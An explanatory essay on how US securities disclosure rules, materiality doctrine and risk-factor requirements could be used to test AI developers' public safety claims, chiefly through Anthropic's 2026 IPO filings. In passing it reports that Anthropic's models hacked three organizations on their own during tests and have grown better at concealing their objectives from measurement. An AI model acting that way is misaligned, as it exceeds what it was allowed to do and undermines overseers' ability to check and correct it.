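# What mandatory financial disclosures could reveal about AI developers' safety risks

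## What companies must tell investors, and which AI developers are covered

Securities law governs how companies raise money by selling shares, bonds and other investments. In the United States it rests mainly on two statutes that Congress passed after the stock market crash of 1929. The Securities Act of 1933 covers the sale of new securities to the public, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers trading afterwards. Both work chiefly through disclosure. A company that wants to sell securities to the public must publish a description of its business, finances and risks, and keep it current while the public holds its shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which the 1934 Act created, writes and enforces the detailed rules.

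Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now fall under SEC disclosure rules. Most of what outsiders know about the dangers of those models comes from the developers themselves, through blog posts, test reports and published policies. Here, a safety claim is any public statement by a developer about the dangers of its models, its safeguards or its commitments. Developers have wide freedom to choose what these claims cover, but less in financial filings, where SEC rules fix the topics, an outside auditor examines the yearly accounts, and investors can sue over false statements. Readers can therefore compare a safety claim with what the same company told its investors. How much this reveals depends on what companies must disclose and which developers must disclose anything.

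### Why the law compels disclosure

The seller of a share knows far more about the company than the buyer, who cannot walk in and read its contracts. A House of Representatives committee reported in 1933 that Americans had bought about $50 billion of new securities in the decade after the First World War, and that half of them had proved worthless. Some states already had officials judge whether each offering was fair. Congress chose a lighter method for the whole country, requiring companies to tell the truth about what they were selling and leaving investors to decide whether to buy.

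The choice still affects how much weight a filing deserves as evidence, because the SEC does not certify that a company is sound or that its filing is accurate. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus," and that anyone who claims otherwise commits a crime.

Market pressure alone may not lead AI developers to disclose what they know about safety risks. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave the classic argument that mandatory disclosure might be unnecessary. If investors know that a company has some piece of information, they will assume that anything it withholds is bad news. The company with the best news therefore discloses it, then the company with the next best, until only those with the worst news stay silent. The argument fails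 when disclosure would harm the company in other ways, such as by helping competitors, or, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985, when investors cannot tell whether the company has the information. Both exceptions fit AI developers rather well. Test results can reveal technical secrets, and outsiders seldom know which tests a developer ran, so silence about a dangerous capability might mean a bad result, a good result or no test.

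### The four main filings

Four kinds of document carry most of what a US public company must disclose.

| Filing | What it contains | When it is due |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prospectus (Form S-1) | Business, risk factors, up to three years of audited accounts, management's discussion of the results, lawsuits, governance, executive pay, planned use of the money | Before the first sale to the public |
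| Annual report (Form 10-K) | Largely the same topics, brought up to date, with audited accounts for the year | 60, 75 or 90 days after the year ends, depending mainly on the company's size and how long it has been public |
| Quarterly report (Form 10-Q) | Unaudited accounts, management's discussion, material changes in risk factors and lawsuits | 40 or 45 days after each of the first three quarters |
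| Current report (Form 8-K) | One event from a fixed list, such as a major contract, a change of auditor or a material cybersecurity incident | Usually four business days after the event |

Form S-1 is a registration statement whose main part is the prospectus. It also includes exhibits, such as the company's charter and its most important contracts. The exhibits are easy to overlook but sometimes more informative than the prospectus, because the company wrote the contracts to bind a business partner rather than to inform the public.

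The risk factors and management's discussion are the parts of the prospectus and the annual report that matter most for safety. Risk factors describe what makes the investment risky. In management's discussion, the company explains its financial figures and must also cover known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on its results. If a developer's managers already expected safety requirements to delay a major product and cut revenue, that expectation would belong in management's discussion.

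A company going public may first submit its draft prospectus to the SEC confidentially. SEC staff comment on the draft, and the company revises it. If the company goes ahead, it must publish the prospectus and all earlier drafts at least 15 days before its road show, the meetings where it markets its shares. If it abandons the offering before filing publicly, the drafts stay confidential. SpaceX's *Confidential Draft Submission No. 1 Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated March 30, is now public. Comparing a first draft with the final version shows what a company added or removed during the SEC's review.

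After the sale, a company must file periodic reports. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic ticked the box for a "non-accelerated filer," a category that includes companies new to the public markets, whatever their size. Its first annual report is therefore due 90 days after the end of 2026, on March 31, 2027, and its first quarterly report about six weeks later, in mid-May. An SEC proposal would let companies report half-yearly instead of quarterly, but it was still pending in late November, when Knowledge at Wharton published *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026).

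The current report is the only one of the four that is triggered by events rather than due on a schedule. None of its listed triggers mentions AI, so when a model causes harm or acts outside its intended limits, the developer must file one only if the event fits a trigger written for something else. The developer may also report the event voluntarily under a catch-all item for "other events."

### What "material" means

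Most of these duties cover only material information, meaning information likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision, given everything else that investor knows. The definition comes from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *TSC Industries v. Northway*. Northway, a TSC shareholder, complained that the document asking shareholders to approve the sale of TSC's assets to National Industries left out facts about National's influence over TSC, where it held about a third of the voting shares and had placed nominees on the board. The appeals court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court rejected that test as too loose because it worried that fearful managers would bury shareholders in what Justice Thurgood Marshall called "an avalanche of trivial information." It instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable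 investor would have seen the omitted fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

That works well enough for facts about the present, but it is harder to apply to events that may not happen. The Court addressed such events in *Basic v. Levinson* in 1988. Basic Inc., which made materials for the steel industry, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it was. Shareholders who had sold their shares before the merger announcement sued. Basic argued that talks become material only once the parties have agreed on the price and structure of the deal. The Court rejected that rule and held that materiality depends on weighing the probability that the event will occur against its magnitude for the company.

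The Court borrowed an observation from Judge Henry Friendly of the federal appeals court in New York, who wrote that being bought out is the most important event in a small corporation's life, "to wit, its death," so even early and uncertain talks can be material. The same reasoning applies to an AI accident large enough to destroy a developer. Investors would want to know about that risk at a lower probability than they would for a smaller accident.

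Under *Basic*, a company does not have to disclose information just because it is material. The opinion states, "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading under Rule 10b-5," the SEC's main anti-fraud rule. A company has that duty only when a form or rule calls for the information, or when the company has said something that would be misleading without it.

A later case, *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), concerned product safety more directly. Matrixx sold Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70% of its sales, and had received reports of users losing their sense of smell. The company argued that so few reports could not be material because they did not show a statistically significant link. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, reasoning that doctors, regulators and investors all act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance. It added that the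 existence of complaints is not enough to make them material, and that their source, content and context matter. An AI developer therefore could not safely treat serious incidents as immaterial just because there were only a few.

Accountants have wanted something more mechanical, and many have used 5%. Under this rule of thumb, an error in the accounts that changes a figure by less than 5% is presumptively immaterial. The SEC's staff addressed the practice in 1999 in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99*. They accepted 5% as a first step in the analysis but wrote that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law." A smaller error can still be material, for example if it:

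- turns a loss into a profit, or hides a change in a trend
- hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations
- concerns a part of the business that the company has presented as important
- affects compliance with regulations or loan terms
- raises managers' pay
- conceals an unlawful transaction

The bulletin is guidance on accounting errors and lacks the force of law, but courts have found it persuasive and applied its reasoning to other omissions. In *Litwin v. Blackstone Group* (2011), investors alleged that the investment firm Blackstone had omitted from its prospectus trouble at some of the companies it owned. The sums were small relative to Blackstone as a whole, but the appeals court let the suit proceed, partly because the trouble was in the firm's flagship business.

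### A worked example

For Anthropic in 2026, the 5% rule of thumb produces thresholds ranging from about $28 million to about $4 billion, depending on which figure it is applied to. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reported revenue of $16,956 million for the three months to September 30, 2026, and 5% of that is about $848 million. But accountants more often apply the rule to profit or loss. Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter was $567 million, 5% of which is about $28 million. For the first half of the year, Rijo gave a net loss of $80,748 million, 5% of which is about $4 billion.

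The $848 million figure is also an unreliable threshold for accounting errors. A $600 million error would fall well below it but would still be enough to turn the quarter's operating loss into a profit, one of the warning signs in the SEC staff's bulletin.

Now consider a loss that has not happened. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance over the coming year of an accident that would cost Anthropic $100 billion. The expected cost is the probability times the size of the loss:

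0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million

This is less than an eighth of $848 million, but the risk could still be material for several reasons.

The 5% rule is a test for mistakes in reported amounts, but the question here is what to tell investors about the future. Multiplying also treats a small chance of losing $100 billion as if it were a certain bill for $100 million. Anthropic could pay that bill out of little more than half a day's revenue, whereas a $100 billion loss would exceed the $91.6 billion that Anthropic (2026) says it received from its initial public offering, before fees and expenses. *Basic* calls for balancing probability and magnitude, but it does not require multiplying them.

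The result also depends on the probability assigned to the catastrophe. At 1 in 100, the expected cost rises to $1 billion and passes the threshold, which it reaches at about 1 in 118. Companies have no record of past AI catastrophes to help them choose between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and two careful people inside the same company could easily differ by more than that factor of ten.

Finally, the "total mix" of information already available to investors matters. Investors had already heard Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warn in September that AI development needs to slow down (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). They would learn little from another general warning, but could learn a great deal from a specific internal estimate or a failed test of a safeguard that the company had publicly praised, even if the expected cost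 in dollars were the same.

In practice the company makes the first judgment, with its lawyers and auditors. A court may review it years later, if anyone sues.

### Developers that file with the SEC

**Anthropic**, which makes the Claude models, sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement on June 1, 2026, and announced this the same day (Anthropic, 2026). It published its prospectus on October 26. The first amendment, on November 2, added third-quarter accounts and new risk-factor language about the company's safety framework, its policy linking model capabilities to required safeguards. Rijo explained that such amendments usually answer comments from SEC staff or update the accounts. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share. The registration took effect the next day, and the shares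 have traded on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT since November 19. Anthropic reported a final price of $83 a share and a total of about $93.5 billion raised from the public, including proceeds from shares that existing holders sold.

Buyers of those shares gained information but little control. According to the prospectus, a Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board, and a company of the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

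**SpaceX** owns xAI, which develops the Grok models. It published its prospectus on May 20, 2026, which Fortune (2026) described as the first official look at the finances of the company, founded in 2002. It went public in June and raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the past results of xAI, which SpaceX acquired on February 2, and of the social network X, which xAI had acquired the year before. The public can therefore learn about xAI's risks from its parent's filings. For instance, MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) picked out passages about xAI's exposure to AI laws in the European Union, California and New York.

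SpaceX reports AI as a separate segment, a part of the business with its own line in the accounts. According to figures that the investor Tunguz (2026) took from the prospectus, the segment brought in $3.2 billion of SpaceX's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025 and lost almost twice the amount it brought in. Even these figures don't isolate AI development, because the segment also includes advertising on X.

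**Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft** have filed annual and quarterly reports for years. All three build advanced models, but they are so large that their AI units can be hard to see in those reports. Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was above $400 billion, so 5% of it is more than $20 billion. An incident costing $848 million, which would reach the threshold for Anthropic's third quarter, would equal about 0.2% of Alphabet's annual revenue. Alphabet could still have to disclose it for the reasons other than size that the SEC staff listed, and the Blackstone decision would help anyone who argued that AI is now central to the company.

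The accounts themselves reveal little about AI safety. A company divides its business into segments based on how its top managers review it, and in their annual reports for 2025 none of the three had a segment for AI models. Alphabet put the cost of developing its general-purpose models into a category for company-wide activities, and its accounts do not show how much Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, spends on safety. Meta reported one segment for its apps and another for virtual and augmented reality. Microsoft spread its AI products across three segments.

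### Developers listed in Hong Kong

Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They publish a prospectus, audited annual accounts and half-year results under the exchange's rules, but do not file annual reports with the SEC. US rules exempt a foreign company from filing if it lists abroad, publishes its main investor documents in English, and has not listed or publicly offered its shares in the United States. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, is listed in both New York and Hong Kong, so it does file with the SEC. It uses forms for foreign companies, which allow four months for the annual report and require no quarterly report.

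The Hong Kong regime is broader in one respect, because its disclosure duty does not depend on a list of events as the American current report does. A listed company must disclose inside information, roughly anything not generally known that would be likely to move its share price materially, as soon as reasonably practicable. Nasdaq's listing rules contain a similar requirement of prompt disclosure, which on paper binds Anthropic and SpaceX, but it is a condition of listing that the exchange, not the SEC, enforces in the first instance.

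### How a large developer can stay private

The most important developer missing from the public record is **OpenAI**, which makes ChatGPT. On June 8, 2026, the company announced in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it had submitted a draft prospectus. It wrote that it had not decided on timing because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company." In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026. Berkowitz and Phifer quoted him as saying that he was happy to work on safety and alignment "as a private company." OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that he expected the company to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, December 1, 2026) narrowed this to the first half of the year and added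 that OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion from private investors in the meantime.

Altman's reason may be sincere, but the public cannot yet read the audited accounts and risk factors that OpenAI has submitted to the SEC in draft. An OpenAI executive told the Associated Press that once a company is public, "people are checking your balance sheet, the SEC is governing you and so on" (Fortune, 2026).

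Size alone does not force a company to go public. OpenAI could lawfully remain private in March 2026 even though it valued itself at $852 billion, a figure reported in NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*. But a private company has to stay within two sets of limits.

The first concerns how it sells shares. The Securities Act requires companies to register public offerings but exempts private ones. The most popular exemption, in the SEC's Regulation D, lets a company raise unlimited sums from "accredited" investors, the institutions and individuals whom the SEC presumes able to look after themselves. A person with more than $1 million in wealth, excluding their home, qualifies. Within 15 days of the first sale, the company files a short notice that gives the amount of the offering but includes no financial statements or risk factors. Companies that are going public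 can use private sales too. On the day it closed its public offering, Anthropic closed an unregistered sale of about $26.0 billion in non-voting shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

A company with more than $10 million in assets must also start reporting once a class of its shares has 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not accredited. The limit used to be 500 holders of any kind, which was one reason Google went public in 2004. In 2012 Congress raised the limit and stopped counting employees who received their shares as pay. A fund that pools money from hundreds of people generally counts as one holder. A developer that watches its shareholder list can therefore stay below the limit for a very long time.

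Large private investors negotiate for information. The template contract of the National Venture Capital Association, an American trade group, gives major investors yearly and quarterly accounts, a budget and the right to inspect the company's books. An investor putting in a billion dollars can also ask to see the results of safety tests or to question the people who ran them. The company does not have to agree, and the investor normally promises to keep whatever the company shares confidential.

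Many private companies pay staff in shares under the SEC's Rule 701. A company that sells more than $10 million of shares this way in a year must give the recipients financial statements and a description of the risks. A private AI developer may therefore have written risk factors that its employees can read but the public cannot. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are also both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law requires them to send stockholders a statement at least every two years on how they have pursued that purpose, but they do not have to send it to anyone else.

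The SEC's anti-fraud rule also covers private sales of securities, so a developer that lied to a private investor about its safeguards could face a lawsuit or an SEC case. Outsiders would be unlikely to spot the lie, because they could not compare what the developer told the investor with what it said publicly.

Other companies' filings can fill part of the gap. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) drew on Amazon's quarterly report, which showed a gain on its Anthropic shares, and on court papers that recorded a $450 million settlement payment. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and includes a share of OpenAI's losses in its own results. For the quarter that ended in September 2025, the stake cut Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion, which implied that OpenAI had lost roughly $10 billion or more. Such financial figures are useful, but a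 partner's accounts will rarely explain what the developer's own managers think could go wrong with its models.

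## Deciding which safety claims a filing can test

Even when a developer files with the SEC, readers cannot use its filings to test many of its safety claims. Some claims are too vague to be proved false, and others concern matters that no rule requires a company to report, so the filing would look the same whether the claim was true or false. Setting these claims aside first saves a lot of reading. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus at about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

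### Turning a claim into a test

The procedure has five steps.

1. Copy the claim word for word, and note who made it, when, and for which company.
2. Split it into separate assertions, and set aside any that are too vague to be false.
3. Decide whether each assertion describes a past event, a current practice, resources devoted to safety, a promise about future conduct, or an opinion or probability.
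4. Work out what the company would have to report if the assertion were false, and in which part of which filing. If no rule would require anything, silence in the filing cannot test the assertion.
5. Read that part for the same company and period, and record whether it confirms the assertion, contradicts it or leaves it open.

Anthropic claims to have safeguards that detect and block misuse of its models. Its prospectus repeats this claim but concedes that the safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already got around them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). In the amended filing, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms contributed 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra. Revenue for that period was $33.2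 billion, so those customers paid roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

A reader can therefore rule out the most generous interpretation of the claim, that Anthropic stops rule-breakers before they become paying customers. It is hard to conclude much more, because the estimate combines dangerous misuse with commercial breaches, and a customer who resells access without permission may endanger nobody.

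### Five kinds of claim

Claims about past events are the easiest to test, because they are already true or false when the company makes them. ABC News reported that Anthropic said its models had hacked three organizations on their own during tests. Readers can look for those three cases in a filing's risk factors, its section on lawsuits and, if one of the organizations seeks compensation, the notes to the accounts. A filing that described such hacking only as a future possibility would conflict with Anthropic's public statement.

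A claim about current practice goes out of date. In its August 2025 model card for Grok 4, a summary of the model's tests and safeguards, xAI wrote that it used filters to reject requests about biological and chemical weapons. SpaceX now describes xAI's business and risks in its own filings, but if a 2026 prospectus differed from the model card, xAI might only have changed its filters in between.

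Claims about resources cover how much money, staff or computing power a developer devotes to safety. OpenAI made the best-known one in July 2023, when it pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

A filing can show that a company will soon have to keep a promise about its future conduct, even though the promise can't yet be judged true or false. Rijo found that the November 2 amendment to Anthropic's prospectus added a statement that the company "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. Readers of the annual report due in March 2027 can check whether Anthropic crossed that threshold, which is set in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and what it did next.

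They will need the right version of the policy, because a company that rewrites a promise before it falls due can truthfully report that it complies. According to the newsletter article *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the original text of Anthropic's policy implied that the company would pause development in some circumstances but never promised it, and let the company revise its commitments if competitors did not match them. Version 2.0, published in October 2024, replaced some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones. Within a week SaferAI, an organization that grades developers' risk management, had cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on a forum for the effective altruism movement, alleges that Anthropic also dropped several commitments, including one to plan for pauses, without openly acknowledging it.

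Opinions and probabilities are the hardest claims to test. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. No filing could show that range to be right or wrong.

| Kind of claim | Where to look in the filings | What the comparison can establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
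| Past event | Lawsuits, notes on possible losses, risk factors, current reports | Whether investors got the same account as the public |
| Current practice | Description of the business, risk factors, governance | Whether the company qualified the claim when writing for investors |
| Resources for safety | Research and development expense, segment note, management's discussion, executive pay | A rough ceiling on spending, but rarely the amount |
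| Promise about future conduct | Risk factors, management's discussion, contracts filed as exhibits | Whether the moment to keep the promise is near, and whether a contract makes it binding |
| Opinion or probability | Risk factors | Whether the company told investors something inconsistent with the opinion or the facts behind it |

### Why vague praise is hard to challenge

On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic describes its legal form as consistent with its "commitment to" AI safety and responsibility. It is hard to think of an event that would prove this false. Lawyers call such language puffery. Courts usually dismiss lawsuits that rest on it because they assume reasonable investors ignore a company's general praise of itself.

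In a case decided in 2009 by the federal appeals court in New York, shareholders of JPMorgan Chase complained that the bank had praised its integrity and its "highly disciplined" risk management while, they alleged, it was helping the energy company Enron hide debt. The court held that no investor would take such statements seriously, since almost every investment bank makes them. The same test works for AI developers, because a statement that every competitor would willingly publish carries almost no information.

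Safety claims can still be specific enough to sue over. Massey Energy, a coal company, repeatedly told investors that it put safety first and published an accident rate that compared well with the industry's. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners. Shareholders sued, alleging among other things that Massey had understated the accident rate, and in 2012 a federal judge in West Virginia refused to dismiss the case. The shareholders could check the published rate. Investors could similarly check an AI developer's published figure for the percentage of dangerous requests its filters block, but not a general statement that it takes safety seriously.

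This creates an awkward incentive, because the developer that publishes the most precise safety claims also takes on the most legal risk.

### When an opinion can mislead

Companies often phrase important statements as beliefs. In the registration statement for a 2005 share offering, Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said it believed its contracts with drug makers and others were lawful. The federal government later sued, alleging that Omnicare had taken kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought the shares also sued. In the funds' case, *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court explained when an opinion in a registration statement breaks the law.

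Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that a statement of opinion is false if the company does not hold the opinion or if the statement contains a false fact, but not merely because a sincere opinion turns out to be wrong. Her example was a chief executive who says she believes her company's televisions have the best resolution because of a patented technology that competitors lack. If the company has no such technology, the statement is false even if she sincerely believes the televisions have the best resolution.

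An opinion can also mislead by what it leaves out, because investors assume that a company has a sensible basis for what it writes in a formal filing. If a company writes that it believes its conduct is lawful, investors will think it asked a lawyer. The statement could mislead them if the company had not, or if it knew that the federal government took the opposite view.

The Court also set limits. A company need not mention every fact against its opinion, because investors understand that opinions rest on weighing competing facts. For example, it would not have to reveal that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues approved. Investors who sue must identify particular missing facts about the basis for the opinion, which Kagan acknowledged would be "no small task."

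Appeals courts have since applied this reasoning to the SEC's main anti-fraud rule too. In *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), investors sued the drug company Sanofi for expressing optimism about approval of a multiple sclerosis drug without disclosing that US regulators had repeatedly criticized the design of its trials. The court ruled for Sanofi, partly because sophisticated investors expect regulators to raise concerns during a drug review.

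Suppose an AI developer wrote in its prospectus that it believed its safeguards were adequate for its current models. Investors would assume that somebody had tested the safeguards. If nobody had, or if the main outside tester had just reported that they failed, the statement could mislead investors even if every executive believed it. If only one of many testers had doubts, that probably would not make the statement misleading.

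### Probabilities of catastrophe

In a 2023 podcast interview, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization at 10% to 25%. That could include disasters that most people survive. Nolan describes the range more narrowly, as the probability that AI destroys humanity.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026, and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives." The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), replied that Coxon was right. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10% "within the decade" and wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence," meaning AI far more capable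 than people. He added that the risk from current models is low, which most headlines left out. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* gives the time horizon as the next 10 years, but "within the decade" could also mean by 2030.

Seven weeks later Anthropic published its prospectus. According to ABC News, the company wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers," regulators and others that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. The sentence contains no probability and does not identify the people inside the organization who raised concerns.

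One can reasonably argue that this is enough. State of AI had predicted that the lawyers would describe the danger as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and liability, but Anthropic named existential risk outright and admitted that its own people worry about it. SEC rules do not require a probability. Any number would be a guess about an unprecedented event, and some serious researchers put the probability near zero. A figure such as 15% in a prospectus might give the false impression that it was based on measurement. Investors could also find Amodei's and Hubinger's estimates in the press, so repeating them would have added little.

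*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads AI companies' documents closely, disagrees. It objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and "only in the passive voice," and that the company plays down the danger "quite a lot." The passive voice matters because "concerns have been raised" leaves open whether the managers share those concerns. In Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a parody of risk factors written before the filing came out, "the Company's management" states its own view of the end of civilization. The real sentence does not give management's view. Coxon had complained of a similar habit in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible."

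Anthropic also gains little from the analogy with *Omnicare*'s junior lawyer, because Amodei is the chief executive and the law required him to sign the registration statement. An investor who read only the sentence about concerns could not tell whether Amodei thought the chance of catastrophe was one in a million or one in four.

The wording about the probabilities is probably legally adequate, because the estimates were public and openly matters of personal judgment. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is more troublesome because it concerns the present state of Anthropic's research. It also bears directly on the sentence's condition that developers use "appropriate safeguards," which might lead investors to assume that such safeguards exist for future models. However, a court would read that sentence together with other passages that lessen the problem. Nolan reports that Anthropic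 warned its models have become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result."

Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the extinction story comes from the AI industry itself. If he is right, repeating it in a prospectus could cause the opposite error by leading investors to overestimate how powerful the company's products are.

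The public estimates are still useful for checking later filings. If Anthropic told investors next year that it considered a catastrophe extremely unlikely, readers could reasonably ask what had changed Amodei's mind.

### What the accounts show about safety spending

Checking claims about resources against audited accounts often fails, even though both involve quantities. OpenAI's 2023 pledge to its new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, shows why. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date," spread over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never given it the promised share. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

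No SEC filing could have tested the pledge. OpenAI was private and published no accounts, and Microsoft's filings showed only its share of OpenAI's losses. Even a public company does not have to report what share of its computing power it uses for safety research. The promised amount was also unclear, because "secured" could mean chips already running or capacity under contract for later years.

For Anthropic, the two readings of a 20% pledge would differ by a factor of almost 50. The company's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and Sacra puts the nine-month total at $18.8 billion, a fifth of which is about $3.8 billion. Rijo reported that Anthropic had also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for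 compute and infrastructure. A fifth of those is about $179 billion.

Readers can learn little about safety from the $18.8 billion, because Anthropic reports the cost of serving customers together with other computing costs. Before the filing, the analyst Harrison Rolfes said in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that he wanted costs separated "rather than having major cost categories blended together." He was mainly interested in profit margins, but combining costs also makes safety spending hard to identify.

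US accounting rules also require companies to disclose their total research and development expense. This total sets a rough upper limit on how much a developer spent on safety research, but the limit is usually far too high to be informative. Some safety work, such as monitoring for misuse, may also be recorded under other expenses. In addition, a great deal of research makes models both safer and more useful. For example, a developer could truthfully describe training a model to follow instructions as either safety spending or product development.

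Two newer rules break expenses down further. One has required companies since 2024 to disclose the significant expenses that their top decision-maker regularly sees for each business segment. If a chief executive regularly saw a large safety budget in a segment's results, it could appear in the filing. Its absence suggests that the budget was small or that the executive was judging the business on other figures.

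The second rule requires companies to split expenses such as research and development into employee pay, depreciation and a few other categories. It applies to financial years beginning after December 15, 2026, so Anthropic's first full table will appear in its annual report for 2027, which it will publish in early 2028. Readers will see how much of a research budget went to staff, but not how many of those staff worked on safety. The international standard IFRS 18, which also takes effect in 2027, requires a similar split and likewise has no category for safety.

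Management's discussion, required by the SEC's Item 303, may reveal more. Under SEC guidance, managers first ask whether a known trend is likely to continue or an uncertain event is likely to occur. They can leave it out if they conclude that it is not reasonably likely. Otherwise, they must assume that it will happen and disclose it unless a material effect is not reasonably likely.

Management's discussion can be detailed. For example, Rijo quotes Anthropic as attributing its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Anthropic would also have had to explain a jump in safety spending, or a release delayed for safety reasons, if either had changed the results by a similar amount. So if a developer claims to have sharply increased its safety spending but doesn't mention it in management's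 discussion, the increase was probably small relative to the company as a whole.

Silence about future trends is weaker evidence. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a company that stored heavy fuel oil had not discussed a coming international limit on sulfur in ships' fuel. The Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule merely because a company left out something that Item 303 required. They must show that the omission made one of the company's statements misleading. The law on prospectuses is stricter and covers the omission of required information.

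Executive pay offers indirect evidence about a company's priorities. Anthropic did not claim "emerging growth company" status, which would have allowed it to disclose less about pay, so it must explain how it rewards its top executives. Most US public companies update this information each year in a proxy statement, the document they send shareholders before the annual meeting. Readers can check whether bonuses and share awards depend on revenue, the share price or some measure of safety. The company may keep a specific target secret if revealing it would help competitors.

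Microsoft provides a precedent from computer security. In May 2024, after serious breaches of its systems, it announced that it would base part of its senior leaders' pay on progress in security. Its proxy statement that October showed that the change had reduced the chief executive's cash bonus. Satya Nadella had asked the board for the reduction, and he received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. His total pay still rose 63% that year, to $79.1 million, mainly because of share awards.

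## Reading the risk factors

Audited accounts contain little about what a developer's managers fear from their own models. Risk factors contain much more, but they are harder to use as evidence. Anthropic's run to 69,800 words, which would take most people almost five hours to read, and lawyers drafted them to protect the company from lawsuits as well as to inform investors. Knowing what the disclosure rule requires helps readers decide which passages deserve attention.

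### Why the lists are so long

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for the parts of a filing outside the financial statements, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its securities a speculative or risky investment. The company must put each risk under a heading that describes it and explain concisely how the risk affects the company. The requirement has long applied to prospectuses, and in 2005 the SEC extended it to annual reports.

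The SEC revised the rule in 2020 because risk factor sections kept getting longer. It cited research showing that their word count grew by more than 50% between 2006 and 2014, while the rest of the annual report grew by about 10%. Companies must now discuss "material" factors rather than the "most significant" ones, and must put any risk that could apply to every company at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors." If the section exceeds 15 pages, the company must also put a summary of no more than two pages near the front of the report. Anthropic's section is about six times the 15-page threshold. A reader with little time can start with the summary, since the page limit makes the company select which risks to include.

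Item 105 does not require a company to estimate how likely a risk is, how much it could cost, or what the company is doing about it. SEC staff often ask companies to delete reassuring passages from their risk factors, because describing safeguards can make a danger look smaller. So a risk factor that mentions no safeguards does not mean the developer has none.

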